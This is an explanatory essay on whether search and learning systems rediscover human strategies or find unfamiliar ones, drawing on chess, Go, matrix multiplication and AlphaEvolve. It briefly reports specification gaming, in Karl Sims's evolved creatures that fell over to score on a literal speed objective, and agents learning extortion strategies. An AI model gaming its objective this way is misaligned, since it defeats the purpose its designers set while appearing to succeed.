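# When optimizers rediscover human strategies and when they find alien ones

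## What counts as a human or an alien strategy

Programs that learn or search for solutions sometimes rediscover methods people already used, without being shown them. A program that teaches itself a board game may play openings found in old books, and a search through random furniture designs may settle on a table with four legs. Other programs find working solutions that people had never tried, some of which may still confuse experts after long study. The outcome depends on the task and on how people set up the search, and it affects how far anyone can check or trust the result.

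An optimizer is any process that searches for solutions that score well on a stated objective, such as games won, distance walked or faults found. The solution it finds is a strategy, which may be a rule for acting or a finished design. The simplest method, exhaustive computation, tries every possibility, as a program easily can in noughts and crosses. Reinforcement learning works by trial, error and reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that gains reward as it brings a mug closer to the sink and loses reward if it breaks the mug. In self-play, a system learns a game by playing copies of itself, without seeing any human games, which is how Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess. Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidates, copies the best ones with random changes, and repeats. To evolve a walking robot, for example, a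 researcher can measure how far each robot gets before it falls and breed from those that got farthest (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018, *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*).

### Known, followable, computed as people compute it

Calling a machine's solution "alien" may mean that people did not have it before, that people cannot follow it, or that the machine reaches it by a process unlike human thought. These are separate claims. For example, a pocket calculator gives the same products as a schoolchild but uses binary arithmetic that most schoolchildren would not recognise.

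A solution built from features that people chose can still be hard for people to follow. Early machine-learning researchers trained decision trees, which are branching charts of questions, to predict how many moves a chess endgame was from a win. The questions used board features that people had carefully chosen. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) recounts that chess experts still had difficulty understanding the finished trees because they were so complex. A solution can also be both new and readable. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes and rewrites short programs, found record constructions for an old problem in combinatorics, and its developers could read the winning code and spot a symmetry in it.

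Whether people already had a solution depends on which people you count and when the optimizer found it. Dharna and colleagues report that a program for designing quantum optics experiments found a technique from a famous experiment of the early 1990s. Mario Krenn, who wrote the program, had never heard of the technique. They also describe learning agents that found extortion strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose again and again whether to cooperate or cheat. Theorists had published those strategies about ten years earlier, but if the agents had found them first, the result would have counted as a machine discovery.

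Strategies fall into three classes. A strategy is rediscovered if people already knew it and the optimizer reached it without being given it. If a language model's training text described a trick, the model has not rediscovered it. A strategy is novel but learnable if it was new to people and they came to explain or adopt it after study. A strategy is alien if it works, people had not used it, and experts still cannot explain it after serious study. The last two classes differ in legibility. A strategy is legible if a competent person can follow why it works and predict what it will do in new cases.

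*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar scheme of two overlapping circles, one for human knowledge and one for machine knowledge. The overlap corresponds roughly to rediscovery. The machine-only region contains both learnable and alien strategies, and nobody can tell which is which without trying to teach them to people. "Alien" is therefore a provisional label that applies only to strategies people have tried and failed to understand.

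The classes don't depend on how the system computes its answer, since a familiar move can come from an unfamiliar mechanism. They also don't depend on whether the strategy does what the designer wanted. When the computer artist Karl Sims bred simulated creatures for speed, some grew into tall towers that fell over. This is specification gaming, which means scoring well on the literal objective while defeating its purpose, yet the strategy is easy to understand.

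### Five measures and their blind spots

The most direct way to test whether a strategy is human is to compare its choices with people's. Krishnan, Potts and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies* for chess rules that a program had learned from 1,297 moves in beginners' online games. They scored the rules on accuracy, coverage and divergence. Coverage is the share of test positions in which a rule applies. Divergence is the average distance, calculated with a chess engine, between the move a rule recommends and the move the human made in those positions. With Stockfish as the engine, the learned rules came closer to the beginners' moves than random moves did on 100 new positions.

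Random play is a weak baseline, and the scores have other limitations. A rule that applies only where one move is obvious will look very human. An engine that judges moves by strength will rate two equally strong moves as similar even if they belong to unrelated plans. Agreement with beginners is also different from agreement with masters. Most importantly, the scores can't show whether a strategy that makes the same choices as humans makes them for the same reasons.

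Probes can help identify the reasons behind a network's strategy, or at least the information available to it. A probe is a simple model trained to detect a chosen concept in a network's internal activity. To test for a concept such as a threatened queen, a researcher gathers chess positions with and without one, records the network's activity on each, and fits a weighted sum that separates the two groups. If the sum also separates new positions, the network's activity contains that information. Researchers have found human chess concepts in AlphaZero this way.

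Schut and colleagues list several weaknesses of the method. Different sets of example positions can lead to inconsistent conclusions about the same network. A weighted sum can miss a concept that the network stores in a more complex form. Finding a concept in a network doesn't show that the network uses it to choose a move. A more important limit for detecting alien strategies is that a probe can only find what somebody thought to look for. Two networks could do equally well on every test for human concepts even if one of them also relied on a hundred patterns that have no name.

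Predicting the system's next action comes closer to legibility, and Krishnan and colleagues adopt a definition of interpretability that includes people being able to predict a model's behaviour. Experiments on prediction are easy to run. In *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021), participants watched a video of a self-driving car on a highway and picked its next actions from five options, first without an explanation and then with one. In *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), participants only had to guess whether an agent crossing a grid would go up or down.

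A person choosing between two possible predictions will be right half the time by guessing. People can also learn to predict a system's behavior without understanding the reasons for it, as a commuter can predict a traffic light. Some versions of the test measure whether people understood an explanation rather than the system itself. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), observers of a simulated rescue mission had to name the agent's next move "according to the explanation". Prediction scores also vary a great deal between people. Those in *Sequential Explanations with Mental Model-Based Policies* (2020) had high standard errors, possibly because the same explanation affected participants differently. The test can also be too strict. Anyone who could predict every move of a superhuman chess program would play as well as the program, but a person may understand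 a plan without being able to calculate it that far.

Length offers a measure that needs no volunteers. If the shortest adequate explanation runs to thousands of conditions, nobody will hold it in mind. Ai and colleagues turned this into a "cognitive window" with two limits. One concerns learning the rule. They treat a learner as someone searching through all the rules that could be built from the available parts, and count those rules as

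m^n × p^((1+j)n)

where n is the number of clauses in the rule, p the number of basic terms, m the number of sentence patterns, and j the most conditions a clause may have. With the values for their simple game (m = 4, p = 2, j = 2), each extra clause multiplies the search by 32. Four clauses give about a million candidate rules and seven give about 34 billion. The other limit concerns using the rule. Applying it must take less mental bookkeeping than solving the problem from scratch, or the explanation brings no benefit.

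One weakness of judging a strategy by the length of its description is that the length depends on the reader's vocabulary. Krishnan and colleagues describe a chess fork with a short program, in which a piece moves to a square from which it attacks two different squares, but a chess player needs only the word "fork". *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) makes the same point about teaching, where a concept the learner already has shortens every later rule that uses it. A strategy that takes a very long description today may need a shorter one once somebody invents the right terms.

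The most demanding measure is how much people improve after studying an explanation of the strategy. Donald Michie, a pioneer of machine learning, proposed it in 1988. As *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recounts, Michie distinguished three kinds of learner. Weak learners only get better with data, strong ones also express what they have learned in explicit symbols, and ultra-strong ones also teach it to people, who then perform measurably better. Because people also improve through practice, the effect of an explanation is the average score of people who studied it minus the average score of people who studied the same examples without it, both on new problems.

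That difference can be negative. Ai and colleagues disguised noughts and crosses as an "Island Game" and had a program learn winning rules. They compared 29 people who saw explanations of the rules with 29 who taught themselves. The explanations helped on positions winnable in two moves, by a margin that chance would produce about 3 times in 100, but made no difference on one-move wins. On three-move wins, where the rule ran to seven clauses, scores fell after people read the explanation. This fits the cognitive window, though the evidence is thin. The researchers used participants' written answers from the same experiments to estimate how many clauses people could manage, and a parallel trial with students left only two people in the comparison group.

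Explanations that seem good can also fail to improve people's scores. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) taught volunteers to find a fault in a circuit by choosing the test that splits the possible locations most evenly. Language models wrote one set of explanations, and an expert wrote a concise set. Language-model judges rated explanations of the machine-written kind above the hand-made templates that had taught people successfully in earlier studies. Among 144 participants, neither set produced a significant gain over self-teaching. In a later, exploratory analysis, only the expert-written set helped people who had started well.

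Halving the suspects is an old human strategy, familiar from twenty questions. If people don't improve after reading an explanation of it, the explanation or the reader may be at fault, so their failure does not show that the strategy is alien. Schut and colleagues presented AlphaZero's ideas to four chess grandmasters, who could generalise from example positions without any explanation in words. To fairly call a strategy alien, researchers would need learners that skilled, several kinds of explanation and far more time than an online experiment allows.

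### Why the published cases do not give a rate

Two large collections of known cases exist, but neither can be used to work out what proportion of cases falls into each of the three classes.

Lehman and colleagues wrote to mailing lists for digital evolution researchers, received 90 submissions and chose 32 stories for a "greatest hits" collection. Dharna and colleagues extended the idea to the rest of AI with 26 accounts, 16 of them new and 10 from the public record. In their call for stories, reproduced in the supplement, they asked for cases where AI "acted in a way that surprised its creators", especially cases that could seem unsafe, and included a sample anecdote to illustrate the "surprise factor". They also approached researchers directly, including some who had told them a good story over drinks.

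These collections are strong evidence that something can happen, because many of the accounts come from the people who ran the experiments and both teams took care to be accurate. But they are almost useless for estimating how often it happens, since a case had to surprise someone to be included. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 runs produce 950 ordinary solutions and 50 strange ones, and that researchers pass on half of the strange ones but only one in 500 of the ordinary ones. The collection would then hold 25 strange cases and about 2 ordinary ones. Rediscoveries do appear in both collections, but mostly where the rediscovery was itself a surprise.

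Other filters add to this one. Surprise is subjective, and Lehman and colleagues warn that hindsight makes other people's surprises look predictable. They also note that papers by convention report only the final successful experiments and leave out failed and abandoned runs. Good stories also get retold. Sims's falling towers appear in both collections, so a careless count would include them twice. Lehman and colleagues conclude from the number and diversity of their examples that surprise is common in digital evolution. They may well be right, but the examples cannot establish this without a count of the runs that surprised nobody.

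One of their own stories includes such a count, which gives a rate for one task in one system. Richard Lenski's team used Avida, a system in which self-copying programs mutate and compete, to see whether evolution would produce a routine that tests two numbers for equality. The routine evolved in about half of the populations, by a different route each time, and used between 17 and 43 instructions.

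Researchers could get a fair sample by extending this design. They would choose the tasks before seeing any results, run each optimizer many times from different starting points, and report every run. They would set a cutoff date for what counts as already known and have specialists search the literature up to it, since the person who built the system may not know the field. They would not tell the judges which solutions came from a machine. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers about how often they are surprised, which would be much easier but would measure the researchers' expectations as much as the solutions. The most demanding step would be sorting the unfamiliar solutions into learnable and alien, because experts would have to spend weeks on each one, even the dull ones.

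## How many good solutions a task has

The simplest explanation for rediscovery is that some tasks have very few good solutions. If people have searched such a task thoroughly, they have probably already found the solutions that a strong optimizer would find. When a task has thousands of unrelated good solutions, an optimizer can easily find one that nobody has seen, even with an ordinary search method.

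The near-optimal set contains every distinct kind of solution that scores within a small margin of the best. Someone has to choose the margin and decide which differences make two solutions distinct. For instance, two Go openings that differ only by a rotation of the board are the same kind of solution.

### Agreement with people and agreement between runs

A small model, offered only as an illustration, shows what follows. Suppose each run of an optimizer ends in one family of solutions, and let p_i be the chance that it ends in family i. Two independent runs both end in family i with probability p_i × p_i, so the chance that they agree is

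p_1² + p_2² + p_3² + …

The chance that a run matches people is the sum of p_i over the families people know.

A task might have three families of solutions, A, B and C, which runs reach with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Two independent runs then agree with probability 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54. A run matches what people know 70% of the time if they know only A, but 10% of the time if they know only C. The agreement between runs is 0.54 in both cases because it doesn't depend on what people know.

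This is why it helps to run an optimizer again after it produces something unfamiliar. Imagine another task with 100 equally likely families, of which people know 10. A run matches people one time in ten, just as it does on the three-family task when people know only C. But 20 runs make 190 pairs, and about 103 of those pairs would agree on the three-family task, compared with about 2 on the hundred-family task. Many different results suggest that the task has many solutions and people happen to know a few. If the runs keep returning to one unfamiliar solution, that suggests people missed it, and it is better than theirs if it also scores higher.

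The probability of finding each family of solutions depends on the optimizer as well as the task. An optimizer that always starts from the same place, or favours short answers, may keep finding the same family even when thousands exist. A researcher would want to see the same result from optimizers that work differently before attributing it to the task.

Few researchers have estimated such probabilities, but *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) comes close by counting the types of solution that 400 trained networks reached. Separate runs can also agree in part, as AlphaZero runs did in their choice of chess openings. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026), networks trained on the same task developed several internal structures, but in most runs the group of units that produced one slow rhythm stayed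 largely independent of the rest. Researchers could not have distinguished this stable feature from the accidental ones by training only one network.

### Whether harder tasks leave fewer solutions

The model takes the number of families as given. Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins proposed that this number depends on how hard the task is. Under their contravariance principle, harder tasks have fewer solutions, so any two solutions are likely to be more alike. For example, far fewer networks can sort photographs into a thousand categories than can tell one simple shape from another. Cao and Yamins wanted to explain why networks trained to recognise objects develop activity that resembles that in primate brains.

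Cao and Yamins count one task as harder than another if every solution to it also solves the other. The principle is then true by definition, because adding a requirement can never add solutions. The disagreement is about whether tasks that seem harder are harder in this sense, and whether the remaining solutions resemble each other. *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (2026) objects to counting solutions, because a few very different solutions leave more room for variation than many nearly identical ones.

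In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested the principle on 3,400 small networks that carry information forward in time. In one of their four tasks, a network received several streams of signals and had to remember the latest nonzero signal in each. The researchers made the task harder by adding streams, and trained 50 networks from different random starting points at each setting. With more streams, the networks' activity unfolded more similarly, and their error rates on trials twice the usual length varied less. But their connection weights became less alike, so whether the networks converged depended on what the researchers compared. Comparing error rates is also a fairly coarse test of behaviour, since two networks can make different mistakes at the same rate.

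Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, proved a version of the principle for networks with no superfluous units. They call two networks weakly aligned if weighted sums of one network's units, plus a constant, reproduce the units of the other, and strongly aligned if individual units match one to one, apart from their scale. If two networks are weakly aligned at two neighbouring layers, at least a fraction m/d of the units in the earlier layer match one to one, where d is the number of units in that layer and m is the smallest number whose nonlinear response the task requires there. For example, if the layer has 100 units and the task requires the nonlinear response of at least 80, then at least 80 have exact counterparts in the other network, apart from scale. They also proved that for minimal networks, weak alignment at the last layer alone is enough for the units in the earlier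 layers to match too, with vanishingly rare exceptions.

These strong conclusions depend on the networks being minimal, and networks in practical use usually have more units than they need. Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether brains are minimal and whether learning avoids the rare exceptions. Minimality may not be the usual reason networks converge. When Huang and colleagues held constant how strongly training reshaped a network's internal features, larger networks were more alike in activity, weights and behaviour.

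The main evidence against the principle comes from vision. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) compared hundreds of networks with recordings from monkeys' neurons. Up to about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, more accurate networks were better at predicting how the neurons would respond. Above that level, more accurate networks predicted the responses less well. EVA-02, a 2023 network that outperformed people on ImageNet, predicted them about as well as a network from 2019. The most accurate networks had started to use cues such as background textures, which people rely on less.

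A defender of the principle can reply that primate vision didn't evolve to score higher on a fixed set of photographs. That seems right to me as biology, but it makes the principle less useful for prediction, because someone would need to say which tasks are hard in the relevant way before seeing whether the solutions converge.

### Solutions that tie on the test

Optimizers respond only to the score, so solutions with equal scores can differ in everything the score leaves out. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call this underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They trained image classifiers that differed only in the random numbers used during training. The classifiers scored almost the same on ordinary photographs, but their scores varied more on distorted ones. Models that detect eye disease showed the same pattern, with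 scores that varied more on pictures from a type of camera missing from the training data.

The statistician Leo Breiman had described such ties in 2001 and named them the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Choosing 5 predictors from 30 gives about 140,000 possible equations. Many may have errors within 1% of the lowest, yet lead to different conclusions about which predictors matter.

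Cynthia Rudin and other researchers have since argued that a large set of equally good models probably contains a simple one. If so, having many near-optimal solutions makes an unfamiliar result more likely when only performance counts, but it also makes it more likely that there is an understandable solution to find.

### Replaying evolution

Biologists have long had a version of this dispute. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould expected that if the history of life ran again, it would turn out very differently. Simon Conway Morris, another palaeontologist, disagreed, pointing to features that evolved independently more than once, such as the camera-like eyes of octopuses and vertebrates.

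Richard Lenski, whose team ran the Avida experiment, began a laboratory experiment in 1988 with 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* descended from one ancestor. All 12 evolved to grow faster in their new environment. After more than 30,000 generations, only one evolved the ability to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen, although the broth had contained citrate from the start. Zachary Blount, Lenski and a colleague then restarted that population from samples frozen at different times. Later samples were much more likely than early ones to evolve the ability again, which suggests that earlier mutations had made it more likely to evolve.

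In a 2018 review of the wider evidence, Blount, Lenski and Jonathan Losos concluded that closely related populations evolve in surprisingly repeatable ways, especially in overall performance, but that different outcomes become more likely the longer the populations have been separated. An optimizer that starts from human data or a human design likewise shares some of its history with people, so when it reaches the same solution they did, that is weaker evidence that the task has few good solutions.

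### Matrix multiplication

Matrix multiplication gives a cleaner test, because mathematicians have proved how many solutions some versions have. The standard way to multiply two 2×2 matrices (grids of numbers) takes eight multiplications, but in 1969 Volker Strassen found a way that takes seven. Larger matrices can be split into blocks and multiplied the same way, so the work for n×n matrices grows roughly as n^2.807 instead of n^3. Other methods do better on very large matrices.

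In *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022) turned the search for matrix multiplication methods into a single-player game. Their system, AlphaTensor, starts with a three-dimensional array of numbers that represents the multiplication problem. Each move subtracts a simple array, which corresponds to one multiplication, and loses the player one point. The game ends when only zeros remain, so the shortest game gives the method with the fewest multiplications. AlphaTensor trained on its own games and on randomly generated arrays with known answers, and it recovered Strassen's method.

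The number of solutions fully explains that result. *SAT Solvers and Computer Algebra Systems* (2019) recounts that Shmuel Winograd showed six multiplications are not enough, and that Hans de Groote showed there is essentially one way to use seven. Because there is only one family, p_1 = 1, and any optimizer that gets down to seven multiplications must match Strassen's method.

For 3×3 matrices, by contrast, many good methods are known. Julian Laderman found one with 23 multiplications in 1976, and people later knew of four that were essentially different. *New ways to multiply 3 x 3-matrices* (2019) added more than 13,000, and *A Normal Form for Matrix Multiplication Schemes* (2022) put the total above 64,000. If an optimizer were equally likely to find any of 64,000 methods, it would find one of the original four about once in 16,000 runs. An optimizer that finds a method with 23 multiplications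 has therefore not necessarily found Laderman's.

These methods all use 23 multiplications, which a recent proof shows is the minimum for methods with whole-number coefficients. How many families they form depends on how a family is defined. *So Many Ways to Multiply 3×3 Matrices* (2026) reports that 17,376 inequivalent methods fall into only 387 groups when classified more coarsely, by rank pattern. This supports the objection that a count of solutions can hide how similar they are.

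People knew only one method of the relevant type for multiplying 4×4 matrices with 49 multiplications, which was to apply Strassen's trick twice. AlphaTensor found more than 14,000 others. The researchers deliberately encouraged some of this variety by restating the problem in random coordinates before each game. AlphaTensor also found a method that uses 47 multiplications in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, so in that setting people had missed a better solution as well as many equal ones.

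Larger matrices are harder for people, yet they have many more known solutions than the 2×2 case, so a task's apparent difficulty is a poor guide to how many solutions it has. This doesn't refute Cao and Yamins, because they mean the difficulty added by putting more requirements on the same problem, and a larger matrix is a different problem. Allowing fewer multiplications for matrices of one size would make the task harder in their sense.

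### AlphaEvolve's matches and improvements

Google DeepMind's 2025 white paper *AlphaEvolve* tests a much wider range of problems. In its system, also called AlphaEvolve, language models rewrite programs, an automatic scorer runs them, and the models then rewrite the better ones. On more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction in 75% of cases and beat it in 20%. It also searched for ways to multiply matrices of 54 different sizes. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports 38 matches and 14 improvements, which leaves two sizes where it fell short. One of the improvements uses 48 multiplications to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers.

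Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and colleagues (2025) followed up by testing AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*. AlphaEvolve matched the best known results on most of them and improved on several. A notice of the work, *Researchers tested Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve AI coding agent on 67 mathematical problems*, reports improvements on about 20, or 30% of the problems.

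These shares do not measure how often optimizers rediscover human solutions. The researchers chose the problems, and the 67 included some that mathematicians had already solved, where an optimizer can at best match the best known score. The language models had trained on human text that may have described the known answers. A matching score may also come from a different construction from the human one. The same limits apply to the result from *CodeEvolve* (2025), a separate open-source system that equalled or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmarks.

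Georgiev and colleagues compared the constructions themselves in one case. They asked AlphaEvolve for small Kakeya sets, which are sets of points that contain a line in every direction. In four dimensions, after trivial changes of variable, its answer was the same as a published construction outside a three-dimensional slice and similar within it. The team had not given AlphaEvolve the paper, though its language models may have seen it in training.

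Another experiment shows how easily a hint can shift the probabilities. A Nikodym set is a set of points in a plane such that every point of the plane lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. In a plane with q² points, where q is the square of a prime, mathematicians knew how to leave out roughly q^1.5 points. Without hints, AlphaEvolve left out only about q log q, which is far fewer when q is large. The researchers then told it that the better size was possible, but not how to reach it. It improved at once and eventually found several different constructions of that size, so its earlier failure was little evidence about which solutions existed.

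Georgiev and colleagues think AlphaEvolve does best on constructions already within reach of current mathematics that nobody had taken the time to find. On this view, many of its improvements came from tasks that people had not searched thoroughly, and they need not be strange. Mathematicians could interpret and generalise many of the solutions, and two inspired further papers by Tao.

### Learning rules found by machine

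Researchers have also used optimizers to search for the rules by which machines learn. In 2020 Esteban Real and colleagues at Google introduced AutoML-Zero, which starts with empty programs and evolves them into learning algorithms using basic mathematical operations. It produced simple linear models and then small neural networks trained by backpropagation, the standard method of adjusting a network's weights by tracing errors back through it. It later added other techniques that people already used, such as averaging a network's weights during training. When examples were scarce, it added noise in a way that resembled dropout, a common way to keep networks from memorising their training data.

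This is good evidence of convergence, because the starting programs contained no learning method. But the researchers made familiar designs easier to reach by supplying the operations, including ones for vectors and matrices, and by dividing each program into parts for setting up, predicting and learning.

A later search kept some human ideas and replaced others. In 2025 Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a machine-discovered rule for reinforcement learning in *Nature*. People usually design such rules around a chosen quantity, such as the reward an agent can expect. Oh's team used a neural network to set the targets that agents learn from, including targets for predictions with no assigned meaning. They improved this network based on how well many agents learned to play Atari games.

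The resulting rule outperformed leading hand-designed ones on the Atari benchmark and worked on games it wasn't trained on. It had rediscovered bootstrapping, in which an agent uses its later predictions to correct earlier ones. Some of its other predictions carried information about future events that the standard quantities missed. Oh's team had to run experiments to work out what the rule does because it is stored in a network's weights, unlike AutoML-Zero's programs, which were code that researchers could simplify and read. Repeating the whole search from different starting points would show whether people had overlooked those extra predictions or whether they are one of many equally good choices.

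## Chess and Go: known play first, departures later

Researchers rarely repeat a search as large as Oh's, but they have trained AlphaZero on chess several times from different random starting points and compared its progress with five centuries of human games. Go allows a similar comparison. For chess positions with only a few pieces left, researchers can also compare human play with perfect play, because computers have worked out the outcome of every such position.

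### How AlphaZero learns without human games

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network takes a board position, assigns a probability to each possible move, and predicts the result on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). Its weights start out random, so both outputs are useless at first.

The search improves on them by exploring hundreds of possible continuations before each move. Each continuation starts from the current position and follows promising moves until it reaches a position that is new to the search. The network predicts the result from there, and the search adds that prediction to the running average of every move along the way. At each step it follows the move with the highest value of

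Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the move's average result so far, P is the probability the network gave it, n is how often the search has tried it, N is how often the search has tried all the moves in that position, and c sets how much to explore.

As an invented example, suppose c is 1 and the search has tried two moves 100 times in all. Move A has 90 tries, an average result of 0.10 and a probability of 0.7 from the network. Move B has 10 tries, an average of 0.05 and a probability of 0.2. A scores 0.10 + 0.7 × 10/91, or about 0.18, and B scores 0.05 + 0.2 × 10/11, or about 0.23, so the search tries B next even though A has done better so far. B's bonus shrinks with each try, so the search soon goes back to A unless B's results improve.

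When the search ends, the program chooses a move according to how often it tried each one. It plays both sides until the game is over, then adjusts the network's weights to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

where z is the actual result, v is the predicted result, π is the share of tries the search gave to a move, p is the network's probability for that move, and Σ adds up over all the moves. A further term discourages very large weights. The first part shrinks as the network gets better at predicting results, and the second as it gets better at predicting the search's choices. Because the search looks ahead, its choices are usually better than the network's first guesses. A network that imitates them improves, which improves the next search.

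Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave the program the rules of chess, which it needs to find legal moves and score finished games, but no human games, piece values or opening advice. They also made choices that affect learning, such as the network's layout and how much random noise to add so that the program would try moves it would otherwise ignore.

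After four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips, AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish, which had won the 2016 computer championship. In a 100-game match, the fully trained program won 28 games and drew 72. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so it had to be much more selective, using its neural network to choose which moves to examine.

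The team then looked for known openings in AlphaZero's training games. They took the 12 that people had played more than 100,000 times each in an online database, and found that AlphaZero had discovered and frequently played all of them. This is clear rediscovery, but some of the openings are very short. The English Opening is a single pawn move, and White has only 20 possible first moves, so any program that tries them all will play it. The Ruy Lopez is better evidence, because the version on the list takes three moves by each side. Because the team chose openings that were popular with people, the comparison could not reveal any that AlphaZero favoured and people had ignored.

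### Human concepts in the network

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues looked inside the network for the ideas behind these familiar moves. Some of the concepts they looked for, such as king safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move), came from the formula that an older version of Stockfish uses to judge positions. The team wrote another 116, including forks and pins. They tested for each concept at 20 depths in the network and at many points during a million training steps. They trained each probe on up to 100,000 distinct positions from 100,000 archived human games, and tested it on another 30,000 positions.

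The team's fitting method favoured probes that used few of the 16,384 numbers available at each depth. For concepts with a numerical value, the team measured success by r², the share of the variation in the concept that the probe accounts for, which is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that always guesses the average. For Stockfish's overall judgement of a position, r² at the network's halfway point passed 0.75 after 64,000 training steps. Many concepts became easier to detect from about 32,000 steps, and a second training run developed similarly.

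The probes could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, so the network seems to look at least one move ahead before the search begins. The probes did worse on several concepts involving pawns. AlphaZero may not use those concepts, or the probes may miss information about pawns because each probe draws on few numbers and there are usually many pawns on the board.

In 12 of the probes' largest errors, the probe rated White's position more highly than Stockfish's formula did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula doesn't have to account for such captures because its search looks further ahead during exchanges, whereas AlphaZero's network does have to account for them. So even where the two programs share a concept, they may use it differently.

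Chess books commonly count a pawn as 1 point, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9. McGrath and colleagues calculated the piece values that best reproduced AlphaZero's predicted results from piece counts alone. These values came close to the accepted ones after about 128,000 training steps. When the team predicted AlphaZero's judgements from broader concepts instead, material (the total value of the pieces) began to help at about 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility at about 32,000.

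Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the researchers, noticed a similar order before he had seen these measurements. He looked at samples of 100 games between earlier and later versions of the program. After 16,000 training steps, the program lost games because it misjudged material. By 32,000 steps it had learned to judge material, which human beginners also learn first, but it underestimated attacks on its king. By 128,000 steps it was much better at telling which attacks would work.

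The probes may be detecting things that usually accompany these concepts rather than the concepts themselves. To test whether AlphaZero uses a concept, a researcher would want to change only that concept in a position and see whether the move changes, but chess concepts are hard to separate. For example, if a queen is shielding its king from attack, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check. Changing the network's internal numbers instead might produce activity that no real position would cause. The positions also came from human games, so the results may not apply to positions that only AlphaZero would reach.

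McGrath and colleagues also broke the network's activity down into 36 recurring patterns at each depth, 720 in all, without choosing any concepts beforehand. Some patterns clearly tracked possible moves, such as the opponent's diagonal moves, but most of those later in the network remain unexplained. The method may have created some of them by splitting the activity in the wrong places. Others may be ideas that people lack, and researchers have since taught grandmasters a few ideas from AlphaZero's network.

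### First moves and the Ruy Lopez

For the first 25,000 steps, the network gave all of White's first moves similar probabilities. Over the next 35,000 steps, it adopted many standard openings. Advancing the king's pawn two squares, which dominates the earliest recorded human games, became established within about 10,000 steps, or 1% of training. Four standard replies to it rose from 20% to 80% of the network's total probability. These rapid changes came just after the network had learned roughly what the pieces are worth. That order makes sense, because a good opening is of little use to a player who soon gives away a piece. The exact timing depends on the training settings, such as how often the program starts playing with the latest version of its network.

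Human openings developed in the opposite direction. McGrath and colleagues measured the spread of first moves in bits, as −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each move. Raising 2 to the power of that figure gives the number of equally likely moves with the same spread.

| First moves by White | Spread in bits | Equally likely moves with that spread |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero before training | 4.32 | 20 |
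| AlphaZero after a million steps (three runs) | 2.76, 2.81, 3.02 | about 7 to 8 |
| Human games, 1400–1800 | 0.33 | about 1.3 |
| Top-level human games, end of the 20th century | 1.87 | about 3.7 |

Human players' opening moves became more varied over the centuries, while AlphaZero's became less varied during training. This is partly because AlphaZero began with every move equally likely, so its range could only narrow, whereas people learned from one another and inherited a habit of opening with the king's pawn. The earliest human figure is also based on only 135 games, and the noise in AlphaZero's training keeps some probability on poor moves.

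Separate training runs of AlphaZero sometimes settled on different replies to the same opening. In the Ruy Lopez, White's third move brings out a bishop to attack a knight. Black can respond by advancing a pawn to challenge the bishop, the traditional reply, or by bringing out the other knight, the Berlin Defence. McGrath and colleagues compared four fully trained networks. Two gave the pawn move probabilities of 89% and 86%, and the other two gave the Berlin 93% and 89%. The researchers see little theoretical difference between the replies, so both appear to be near-optimal.

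People had long considered the Berlin slightly worse than the pawn move, but it became fashionable after Kramnik used it against Kasparov in their 2000 world championship match. A researcher who had trained only one network might have concluded that AlphaZero confirmed or overturned the traditional choice, depending on the random starting weights.

### Corner patterns in Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19×19 grid and try to surround territory. Players learn joseki, standard corner sequences that people have refined over many generations. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero with much the same loop of network, search and self-play that AlphaZero later used for chess. It played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated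 the champion Lee Sedol.

After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero concentrated on capturing stones, as human beginners do. By 19 hours, its play took account of territory and which groups of stones would survive. The researchers recorded when it first played each of five joseki (standard corner sequences) common among professionals, and which corner sequences it played most at different times. At 10 hours, it most often played a weak move. At 47 hours, it most often played the 3-3 invasion, a joseki in which a player enters the opponent's corner at the point three lines from each edge. Later, it more often played a variation that professionals had not known.

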